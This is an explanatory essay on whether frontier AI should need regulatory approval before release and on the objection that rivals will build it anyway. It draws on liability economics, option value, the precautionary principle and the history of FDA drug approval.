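# Regulating dangerous technologies before release, and the objection that someone else will build them

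## What the dispute is about: building, releasing and racing

Pre-release approval is a rule that forbids anyone from selling, switching on or publishing a product until an authority has accepted evidence of its safety. Most rich countries apply such rules to medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors. People disagree about whether governments should extend them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. One of the most common arguments against doing so is that if one country makes its developers wait, another will build the same thing anyway, and the cautious country will have given up its position for nothing. This is the objection that someone else will build it, or simply "the objection". It has little to do with whether the models are dangerous, and people raised it about the hydrogen bomb and the supersonic airliner long before AI.

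Both camps use words such as "build", "deploy" and "win" loosely, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from that.

### From the workshop to the public

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing AI models through a procedure based on the one the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new airliners. The manufacturer designs the aircraft, then builds and flies prototypes, in consultation with the FAA. Together they design ground tests, which show, among other things, how much load the structure can bear, and flight tests in a wide range of conditions. The company may produce and sell aircraft of that design only after the FAA has verified the results. The aircraft therefore exists and flies for a good while before any airline may put it into service. Permission to fly a prototype does not include permission to carry passengers, so a government in a hurry to have a national aircraft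 industry could pay for ten prototypes without waiving any tests.

Other hazardous technologies pass through similar stages, though the boundaries between them differ. Development covers research, construction and testing, until someone outside the developer uses the result. Internal use is the developer's own use of a technology it has not released. The distinction between the two matters a great deal in AI but hardly at all in aviation, where a manufacturer can do little with an unsold airliner except test it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and point out that the most advanced systems exist inside the company first. A model can write code and take over parts of AI research there, so a model that nobody outside has seen may already be helping to build its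 successor.

Release begins when outsiders get access, and it comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from a system closed to everyone but its makers to one whose every component anyone may download. For most purposes, three levels are enough: limited release to selected users, public release, and release in a form that anyone can copy. The biggest difference is between the last level and the other two. As long as a model runs on machines the developer controls, the developer can monitor how people use it, correct it, cut off a user, or withdraw it altogether, even if it is open to the public. The weights of a downloadable model, the huge set of numbers that determine its behaviour, are in effect a single computer file. Once that file is in circulation, the developer can't track or recall the copies, or stop users from removing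 the safety controls.

A cautious developer can therefore move along the scale slowly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the order: a hosted version for a few selected customers, then a wider circle, and the weights only if the developer is confident by then that they pose minimal risk to society at large. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four successively larger sizes over nine months and used the intervals for research with outside partners. Keeping the stages separate depends on security. Stability AI also planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked twelve days after the first hosted release. Weights can also be stolen before any release, since a spy can copy the file once training is finished.

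### Approval and the measures that resemble it

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the well-known schemes for graded release all leave the decision to the developer. Approval gives that decision to a regulator. As *Certified Safe* defines it, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without the regulator's explicit consent, and the regulator decides on the basis of experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The firm bears the burden of proof.

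An authority can require approval at any stage, including development. *Certified Safe* proposes two approval points for large AI models, one before training begins and another before release. Someone who favours "approval for AI" could therefore mean approval before training, before release, or both. The objection that someone else will build the technology is far stronger against a rule that delays training than against one that delays sales.

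People often mistake two weaker measures, notification and voluntary testing, for approval. Under a notification rule, a developer must tell an authority, for instance, that it is training a very large model or that an accident has occurred, but it need not wait for an answer. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the United States had safety reporting requirements for AI companies under an executive order of President Biden, which President Trump rescinded as one of his first acts in office. Laws that require developers to publish their safety procedures are similar to notification rules. Voluntary testing is weaker still, because the developer decides whether to test and what to do about the results.

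People confuse these arrangements because the same laboratory test can be part of all of them. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model gives real help with making a biological weapon. Under voluntary testing, the company learns this and decides for itself what to do. Under a notification rule that covers test results, an official learns it too. Only an approval rule requires the company to withhold the model.

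Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and it requires nobody's permission in advance. It can still influence what a firm does beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay will take some care. *Certified Safe* treats liability for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, as one more cost that a firm considers when it decides how much risk to run. An approval rule can keep a harmless product off the market because the evidence is incomplete, while liability lets a lethal product be sold and makes the firm pay only after it has done harm. A country can have both, as most do for airliners.

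### When a competition is a race

Firms compete over nearly everything, and most of that competition gives no one a reason to suspend safety rules. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, uses electricity and the motor car as examples. Edison and Ford got rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed much the same, and every developed country now has both technologies. Even the stealth bomber, a purely military invention, left America's enemies with planes that were only somewhat inferior. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country without them had no slightly worse version to fall back on.

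So a strategic race requires rivals, an advantage to being early that latecomers cannot easily overcome, and an outcome that affects national security as well as sales. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of two states competing to build AI far beyond human ability, represents that advantage on a scale from 0, where the winner gains no advantage by arriving first, to 1, where the winner takes all.

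Some authors reserve the word "race" for the top of that scale. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider the contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In their view, the contest would be a race if it offered the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could dominate everyone else. They argue that a race needs a goal, and that there is no such thing as a race for gross domestic product. This definition is probably too strict for judging policy. A rival's two-year lead in code-breaking or drones would worry a defence ministry enough to make it press for speed, even if that lead fell far short of world domination.

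Whether the present competition in AI meets even the looser description is contested. Talk of a race is common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the contest has no finish line, since each advance leaks to competitors and the competition continues. Yet talk of a race can help bring one about. If one state speeds up because it fears the other, the other sees a threat and speeds up in turn, a pattern that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma.

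### The two arguments

The case for keeping checks in a race rests on the claim that a reason to develop a technology quickly is not by itself a reason to release it without checks. Arbel and Tokson defend a version of this claim. They grant that American superiority in AI can be beneficial, but deny that this justifies abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to every other technology. On this view, a race might sometimes justify unchecked release, but anyone who thinks it does must give a further argument.

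Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, makes the objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The first argument implies that one developer's restraint is useless, and the second that it is harmful because it lets less careful developers get there first.

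Both passages are about building the technology. Amodei writes about stopping or slowing it, and the company's policy covers pausing development. Neither passage implies that a finished model should go on sale untested, and Amodei does not believe that it should. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for mandatory FAA-style testing of frontier models, with a government power to block or reverse releases that fail to meet high safety standards. In the same essay, he wants democracies to stay ahead and deny their adversaries advanced chips. These positions are consistent, just as financing aircraft prototypes is consistent with withholding their certification. A critic who answers a proposal for release tests with "China will build it anyway" is objecting to limits on building and has not yet addressed the tests.

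But many people who raise the objection mean something wider. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, wanted to beat China by out-innovating it and not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations", a phrase that covers rules of every sort. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this outlook the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight makes a country secure because it will then dominate AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject racing, set out its supporters' reasoning that a country wanting above all to be first should avoid any rule that may slow its own development.

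A rule about release may slow development. Sales help pay for the next model, outside users find faults that the developer missed, and preparing evidence for a regulator takes engineers away from other work. But a developer can still use a model it has not released. Stix and colleagues even expect that companies may choose to cut back on external release for competitive reasons and keep their best systems for themselves. If they are right, requiring approval before public release would do little to set a country back in the race.

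A check at release would also miss anything that goes wrong inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require very little disclosure about internal use, and most of their obligations apply only once a system is released to others. People who worry most about that stage will want a check before internal use or before training, and the objection that someone else will build the technology applies fully to those checks.

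Military use complicates the dispute because the advantage comes from using the technology, and building it is not enough. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has argued that the risks of moving too slowly with military AI outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems whose goals do not quite match human ones. But giving a system to one's own armed forces is still a limited release, and is no reason to publish the weights.

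Whether a race justifies going ahead is therefore a separate question at each stage: building, internal use, limited release and unrestricted release. Much depends on how long the check takes compared with the lead, meaning how far one competitor is ahead in capability or time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that safety legislation might add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, which would reduce the United States' advantage over China in computing power from about 10 times to about 9.8. That estimate covers only money, but an approval rule also causes delay. A six-month wait would leave a country that is three years ahead with most of its lead, but could eliminate a lead of three months.

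The rival's conduct also matters. It may continue regardless of what others do, or it may be racing partly because others are, and it may depend on released products to keep up. It also matters who would be harmed if a release went wrong, since the first victims may well live in the country that rushed it.

The objection that someone else will build the technology applies to unilateral restraint, where one country or firm holds back while its rivals remain free to continue. It would not apply to a rule that bound every competitor, provided that someone could enforce it. Amodei sees no meaningful way to enforce such a rule on authoritarian states. Anthropic will not promise to follow its recommendations for the whole industry unilaterally, but it has made a set of commitments that apply if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

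## Why check before release instead of paying for harm afterwards

Most of what people do and sell needs no prior permission, and the law holds them liable only if they cause harm. A man who fells a tree onto his neighbour's garage pays for the damage, but no official inspects the tree beforehand. This system costs little and leaves the decision to the person who knows the tree. Anyone who wants to require approval before a technology is released has to explain why liability would not work just as well.

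*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between the two: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Regulation here means any safety requirement that applies whether or not harm occurs, and pre-release approval is a strict form of it.

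Firms usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot see each firm's circumstances and has to set one standard for all. The best single standard is the level of care that suits the average risk, so the safer firms spend too much on care and the most dangerous ones too little. A firm that expects to pay for its own accidents adjusts its care to its own risk. This advantage shrinks when the danger is common knowledge, as with lorries carrying explosives through tunnels, or when it takes an epidemiologist to recognise it. The developer of a frontier AI model knows the model far better than any ministry does, but a government's weapons specialists may be better judges of whether the model's advice would help someone make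 a pathogen.

The threat of a lawsuit also works only if someone can bring one. A lung cancer may come from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes, and it may appear decades after exposure. Some harms are spread so thinly that no single victim would find it worthwhile to sue. Software that anyone can copy raises the same difficulty, because someone harmed by a stranger's altered copy would first have to find out whose model it was.

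Liability does have an advantage in administrative cost. It incurs court costs only after an accident, while inspectors have to be paid whether or not anything goes wrong. If the threat of liability induced proper care, and that care prevented all harm, the system would cost nothing to administer, because nobody would sue.

Shavell thinks existing law roughly follows these considerations. Courts deal with falling trees and with people who collide while running for a bus, and regulators deal with nuclear plants, drugs and carcinogens. He makes this claim tentatively, based on familiar examples, and grants that interest groups also shape the rules.

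### Firms that cannot pay

For the most dangerous technologies, the ability to pay may matter more than the other factors. Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $100 million to $20 million. Society should want the precaution, because it costs $50 million and reduces expected harm by $80 million.

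Now suppose the plant's owner is a firm worth $1 billion. It can lose no more than $1 billion, whatever a court awards. The precaution would cut the firm's expected loss from $10 million to $2 million. That $8 million saving is less than the precaution costs, so the firm skips it.

Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The utility will treat any liability above $100 million as if it were $100 million. If *h* is the harm, *y* the firm's assets and *q* the chance that a victim sues, the firm behaves as though the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*), the chance of suit times the smaller of the harm and the assets. That product has to reach $6.25 billion before the firm will pay for the $50 million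 precaution in the earlier example. A firm worth $8 billion with an even chance of escaping suit acts as though the harm were at most $4 billion, so it will also skip the precaution. A statutory cap on damages, which many countries grant to nuclear plant operators, weakens the incentive in the same way as a lack of assets.

The figures above assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing if an accident follows, so the precaution would save the firm its whole expected loss of $10 million instead of $8 million. Shavell notes that this makes the incentive stronger under negligence, but $10 million is still far less than $50 million.

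A judgment-proof firm may also go into business when it should not. Without the precaution, the plant's owner bears an expected loss of $10 million, so it will build any plant worth more than that. Society should want the plant only if it is worth over $70 million, the cost of the precaution plus the $20 million of expected harm that remains. Making the precaution compulsory raises the owner's threshold to $52 million. Owners will still build some plants that should not exist because, as Shavell points out, a firm that merely obeys a safety standard does not bear the losses its activity continues to cause. An authority that can refuse approval could stop those plants too, if it knew enough to recognise them.

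Requiring the firm to insure for the full $10 billion would persuade it to take the precaution only if the insurer could tell whether it had done so. A fair premium would then be $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. An insurer can check for a piece of equipment, but will find it harder to judge how well a utility trains its operators. If it charges the same premium either way, the fully insured firm has less reason to be careful than it had when its own $1 billion was at stake. The firm also won't buy such a policy willingly, since nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear.

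Shavell considers other remedies and finds each imperfect. A minimum asset requirement would exclude firms that could easily have paid for the expected harm, though not the actual harm. Making a parent company liable for its subsidiary helps if the parent has money of its own and controls what the subsidiary does. The threat of prison can deter managers who have nothing left to lose financially, but imprisonment is expensive for society. Direct regulation works immediately because a firm must take the required precaution before it may operate, but its value depends on the regulator's ability to choose the right precaution.

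### Using both

Regulation is still not always better than liability, and Shavell's model includes cases where each does better. In his numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and each party knows its own figure while the regulator knows only the range. Without liability, the best standard would require every party to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard when parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued. It also does better at $70,000 and 65 per cent, but the standard does better at $60,000 and 50 per cent.

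Using regulation and liability together works better than using either alone in the first two cases. The authority can then lower its standard to $70 in the first and $76 in the second, because the more dangerous parties will spend more than it requires for fear of paying damages. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance of being sued, the best standard stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing. Shavell concludes that using both is generally best, except where parties have so few assets or face so few lawsuits that liability doesn't change their behaviour. The firm worth $1 billion that could cause $10 billion of harm seems to fall under that exception.

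Where both regulation and liability apply, obeying the regulator generally does not protect a firm from being sued. A different argument for checking in advance is about whether it should.

### Checks that encourage useful activity

Companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause cannot be the only reason governments regulate. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) object that this problem mostly affects small firms, while governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of assets and insurance. Their objection is fair for workplace accidents but weaker for catastrophes, which could exhaust a large corporation's assets and insurance too. They set the problem aside and base their own case for regulation on the mistakes that courts make.

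Suppose a precaution costs 10 and only unsafe designs need it. Without it, an unsafe design has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, after which a court will recognise the design as unsafe four times out of five. Damages must be at least 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) = 125 to make the owner of an unsafe design take the precaution. But suppose courts also mistake safe designs for unsafe ones one time in five, and even a safe design has a 5 per cent chance of an accident. Its owner then faces expected damages of 0.05 × 0.2 × 125 = 1.25 for leaving out a precaution the design did not need. If the owner expects to earn less than 1.25, the project does not go ahead, however much it might have been worth to everybody else.

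A regulator can remove much of that fear by examining the design beforehand, if its finding limits what a court may later award. Because the regulator may be wrong, the model recommends complete immunity after a favourable finding only if even an unsafe design without the precaution would do more good than harm. Otherwise the finding should only reduce the damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that immunity might be efficient for vaccines and other medicines, but not for airplanes. The US Supreme Court has held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration shields the maker of a medical device from lawsuits, but not the maker of a drug.

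The result holds only if society gains more from the activity than the firm does and cannot simply subsidise it, and if the regulator is good enough at telling safe designs from unsafe ones. If firms captured the full value of their activity, courts alone could produce the right outcome, even if they made mistakes. The regulator's finding also arrives without delay in the model, whereas real approval takes time. And because relief from lawsuits is what prompts the extra projects, a country that added an approval rule without changing liability would not get this benefit. Still, the argument weakens the assumption, common on both sides of the dispute about races, that a safety check can only slow an industry down.

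### Harm that nobody can undo

So far we have assumed that somebody already knows how large the risk is. A check before release can also be a way to find out, and then it matters whether the release can be undone.

Two 1974 papers on environmental questions set out the reasoning. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity, and that a good policy will then generally restrict it somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option more often than they should, even if they have no particular dislike of risk. If the forest is left standing, planners can decide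 next year whether to fell it, using what people have learnt by then. Felling it now removes that choice, and a calculation based on averages leaves out the value of keeping it.

One reason to check before release is what economists call quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives this definition and describes the concept as a more formal version of the idea of precaution. This reason to wait applies only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

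The same reasoning applies to a product. Suppose releasing it is worth 100 if it is harmless, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it brings no benefit and does 1,000 of damage. A test would catch 60 per cent of harmful products and would never fail a harmless one. Waiting for the result lowers the value of a harmless release by 10, and a product that fails the test stays off the market.

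| Case | Probability | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95% | 100 | 90 |
| Harmful, test catches it | 3% | −1,000 | 0 |
| Harmful, test misses it | 2% | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected value | | 45 | 65.5 |

Releasing the product at once is worth 45, and testing it first is worth 65.5. A planner who asked only whether the expected benefits of immediate release exceeded the expected harm would release it without testing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, makes the general point that postponing can be the best choice even when acting now has a positive expected value.

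The test is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the loss from delay. It prevents 30 on average (5 per cent × 60 per cent × 1,000). The loss from delay counts only in the 95 per cent of cases where the product is harmless, so testing is worthwhile until that loss reaches about 32 (0.95 × 32 ≈ 30). The test does not have to be very accurate either. If the loss from delay is 10, the test could wrongly reject almost a quarter of harmless products and still be worthwhile.

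A race increases this delay cost. For an ordinary product, it is some months of lost sales and the good the product would have done in that time. In a race, it also includes whatever part of its lead the country loses while it waits. If that raises the total from 10 to 40, the test is no longer worth doing. The objection that someone else will build the technology can be included in the calculation as a number, whose size depends on whether the check delays development or only release.

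The same calculation changes considerably if a release can be reversed. If the maker could limit the damage to 200 by withdrawing a harmful product soon after release, immediate release would be worth 85 and testing first only 81.5. Testing would no longer be worthwhile once the delay cost reached about 6. A developer may therefore reasonably release a hosted AI model, which it can switch off, after less testing than downloadable weights. This difference disappears for permanent harm that occurs before withdrawal, since switching off a model does not eliminate a pathogen it has already helped someone make.

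Under the theory, it is right to go ahead with an irreversible project at once if its benefits are large enough. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), defending the original result against a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*, recall that Arrow and Fisher meant irreversibility only to reduce a project's benefits, which are then weighed against its costs as usual. The original result is also clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When a decision-maker can choose how much to commit, irreversibility does not always favour holding back.

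Fisher and Hanemann accept that the argument for some development is stronger when people can learn about a project only by carrying it out. Their example is oil off the Californian coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to know whether the oil is there. They think this is less typical of environmental harm than the case of a forest, where botanists can study the plants' medicinal properties without anybody felling the trees. New technologies probably fall somewhere between the two. Laboratories can test for many dangers in advance, but some faults appear only when large numbers of strangers use the product. How much release this justifies depends on how much is needed to find those faults. If a thousand selected users would reveal most of them, the argument supports a limited release but gives no reason to go straight to an unrestricted one.

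Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter discusses this for climate change, where people have argued for delaying expensive measures until the science improves. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the damage that builds up during the wait may also be impossible to undo, and a proper calculation has to include both. A supporter of racing can likewise argue that a lost lead may be permanent. If that is true, either choice could do irreversible harm, and the theory alone will not settle whether to wait.

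There is little evidence on how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than accurate ordinary estimates of costs and benefits. This is one study of one kind of decision, and the possible losses in a forest are small compared with those that people fear from the technologies in this dispute. It is still a useful warning against calling a harm irreversible without also estimating the costs and benefits.

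### The precautionary principle

Politicians and campaigners usually appeal to the precautionary principle rather than to quasi-option value. Versions of the principle vary greatly in strength.

The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' environmental summit in 1992. The declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing but leaves open how much to do. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises a threat of harm, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and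 it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. The strongest version forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it will do no harm.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak version of the precautionary principle. But he argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids everything, including the precautions. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Keeping a drug off the market until its safety is beyond doubt harms the patients it would have cured, and economists have tried to measure that harm. Since there are risks in acting, in regulating and in doing nothing, a rule against creating risks gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people believe it does only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. They easily recall vivid and recent dangers, and they give more weight to losses from something new than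 to benefits they never had.

Arms races show the problem with the strong precautionary principle. A hostile power with a decisive lead in weapons would threaten serious harm, and nobody can prove that delaying a technology to test it would not give a hostile power that lead. The principle therefore forbids both releasing the technology untested and waiting for the test.

Defenders of precaution have answered by narrowing the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to disasters they cannot accept. This version does give guidance, since most choices fail these conditions and can be settled by ordinary weighing of costs and benefits.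 Daniel Steel, another philosopher, argues that a version of the principle may recommend a precaution only if the same version, applied to the precaution's own dangers, would not forbid it. Sunstein also came to defend a narrower principle for irreversible harms, under which people should spend a limited amount to keep their options open.

Another reply is that a regulator can require a developer to produce evidence without requiring proof that the product is harmless. Approval authorities do not demand such proof. They approve drugs with side effects and airliners that will occasionally crash. An approval rule like this meets Sunstein's objection as long as the authority considers the losses from delay as well as the danger of release.

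The narrower principles are harder to apply in a race. Gardiner's version works when people could live with the worst case of the cautious option. Someone who believes a rival's lead would be as terrible as an unsafe release will deny that waiting meets this condition. They would have to show how likely a delay of a given length is to lose the lead, and how much worse off the country would then be.

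## How approval before sale works: the case of medicines

In the United States, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice, first before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. The trials in between take several years. The company designs and pays for them, then gives the FDA the results. The FDA comments on the plans and can stop a trial it considers dangerous, but its main job is to judge the evidence the company produces.

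### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests, traditionally in two species for an ordinary chemical drug. It sends the results to the FDA with details of how it makes the substance and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may go ahead if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days and an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects participants, approves it.

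In phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so researchers can find out what dose is tolerable. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers see the first signs of whether it works. In phase 3, researchers usually assign several hundred to several thousand patients at random to get either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. Since the two groups are otherwise alike, any difference in how they fare comes from the drug or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference that large.

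The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. The FDA's *How do I go about getting a drug approved?* lists what the application must cover, including how the drug behaves in the body and how the company makes and packages it. The agency aims to decide within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Most of the waiting happens before the application. "It's the clinical trials that take so long," says Sandra Kweder, a senior official, in the FDA's account of its review process.

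The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which the label must state along with the known risks. It can also require further studies or restrict who may prescribe the drug. Since 1992, it has been willing to approve drugs for serious illnesses without a good treatment based on a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for the benefit patients care about. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* calls this a surrogate endpoint. The company normally has to confirm the benefit after approval.

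Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida training text, points out that nobody knows everything about a drug's safety when it is approved. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them will have liver failure (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after sales begin, and it can add warnings or move to withdraw the drug.

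| Stage | What the company supplies | What happens if the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | Animal tests, manufacturing details, trial plan | The trial may start after 30 days |
| Before sale | Trial results, manufacturing details, proposed label | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | Reports of side effects, any further studies | The drug stays on the market |

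The company has to produce the evidence at every stage. If the FDA doesn't object, the company can begin a trial, in which a few dozen people are at risk and doctors are watching them. But it can't sell the drug, which may put millions at risk, until the FDA approves it. Once the drug is on the market, the FDA has to make a case for removing it.

The requirement also produces evidence that companies would otherwise rarely gather. A phase 3 trial is expensive and may show that the drug doesn't work, so a company that could sell the drug without a trial would often have little reason to run one.

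### Two disasters and two laws

Americans could once buy new drugs that no authority had reviewed. In 1937 a Tennessee company released a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs against infection, made with a solvent chemically related to antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required anyone to. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to trace the 240 gallons the company had made and distributed, and they recovered all but about six gallons. The agency's legal ground for seizing the drug was that the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none.

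A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for years. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), legislators had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but still had not acted, and the deaths hastened the bill's passage. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. The new law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse, and if it did not, the drug could go on sale.

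The second disaster happened mostly outside the United States. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, under the name Kevadon. It was one of the first applications reviewed by Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. By then Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug deformed unborn children. By one common estimate, it harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

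The United States did not escape entirely. The company had given thalidomide to American doctors for experimental use, which the law barely regulated. At least 207 of the patients who took it were pregnant, and 17 of those women later reported deformed infants. The economist Sam Peltzman, whose *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attack on the law that followed, stresses that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the rules of 1938. The check before sale had worked, but the American victims were harmed during the loosely supervised experimental stage before it, which was a kind of limited release.

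President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Thalidomide had reached American patients through drug trials, so the amendments required companies to submit their trial plans to the FDA. They also removed the 180-day limit, so a drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval. The largest change, which had little to do with thalidomide, was that companies had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive drugs of doubtful value, where a former industry medical director complained that drug companies "market so many of their failures".

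In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls on who could prescribe and receive it.

### Why officials fear one mistake more than the other

A regulator can approve a drug that harms people or does nothing for them, or it can reject or delay one that would have helped. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. With a given amount of evidence, a regulator can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

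Officials have good reason to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one. Patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified, and they or their families may sue, while patients who die waiting for a good drug to be approved usually don't know that it would have helped them. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, says that these patients lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, another free-market group, argues that fear of blame has made the FDA demand near-certainty that products will do no harm.

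This argument relies on incentives, but some incentives push the other way. Companies and patients both lobby for faster approval. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists, who saw people dying during the wait, campaigned for earlier access to drugs. The accelerated approvals of 1992 came after that campaign. Because these pressures conflict, finding out how cautious the FDA is on balance requires measurement.

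### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman made the first well-known attempt to measure the amendments' effect. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a substance nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from earlier prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the amendments.

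Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors and patients learn a drug's value by using it, so if many of the older drugs had been failures, their sales should have fallen after a few years. But drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories after four years as after one, 8.3 per cent. He then used prices and sales to estimate what new drugs were worth to buyers beyond what they paid. By this measure the amendments cost consumers $330 million to $400 million a year, which was about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions and far more than the saving on ineffective drugs.

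Peltzman warned readers to treat these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. The paper also leaves out the law's effect on drug safety, so it cannot show whether the amendments were worthwhile if they prevented another disaster like thalidomide.

The assumption that people learn from use is also doubtful. Many patients would get better without treatment, and a doctor who sees them recover after taking a pill will credit the pill. That is why researchers run randomised trials. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved before 1962, and by 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of those were combinations and copies, which Peltzman mostly left out of his calculation, but the number still suggests that ineffective drugs were more than a trivial problem.

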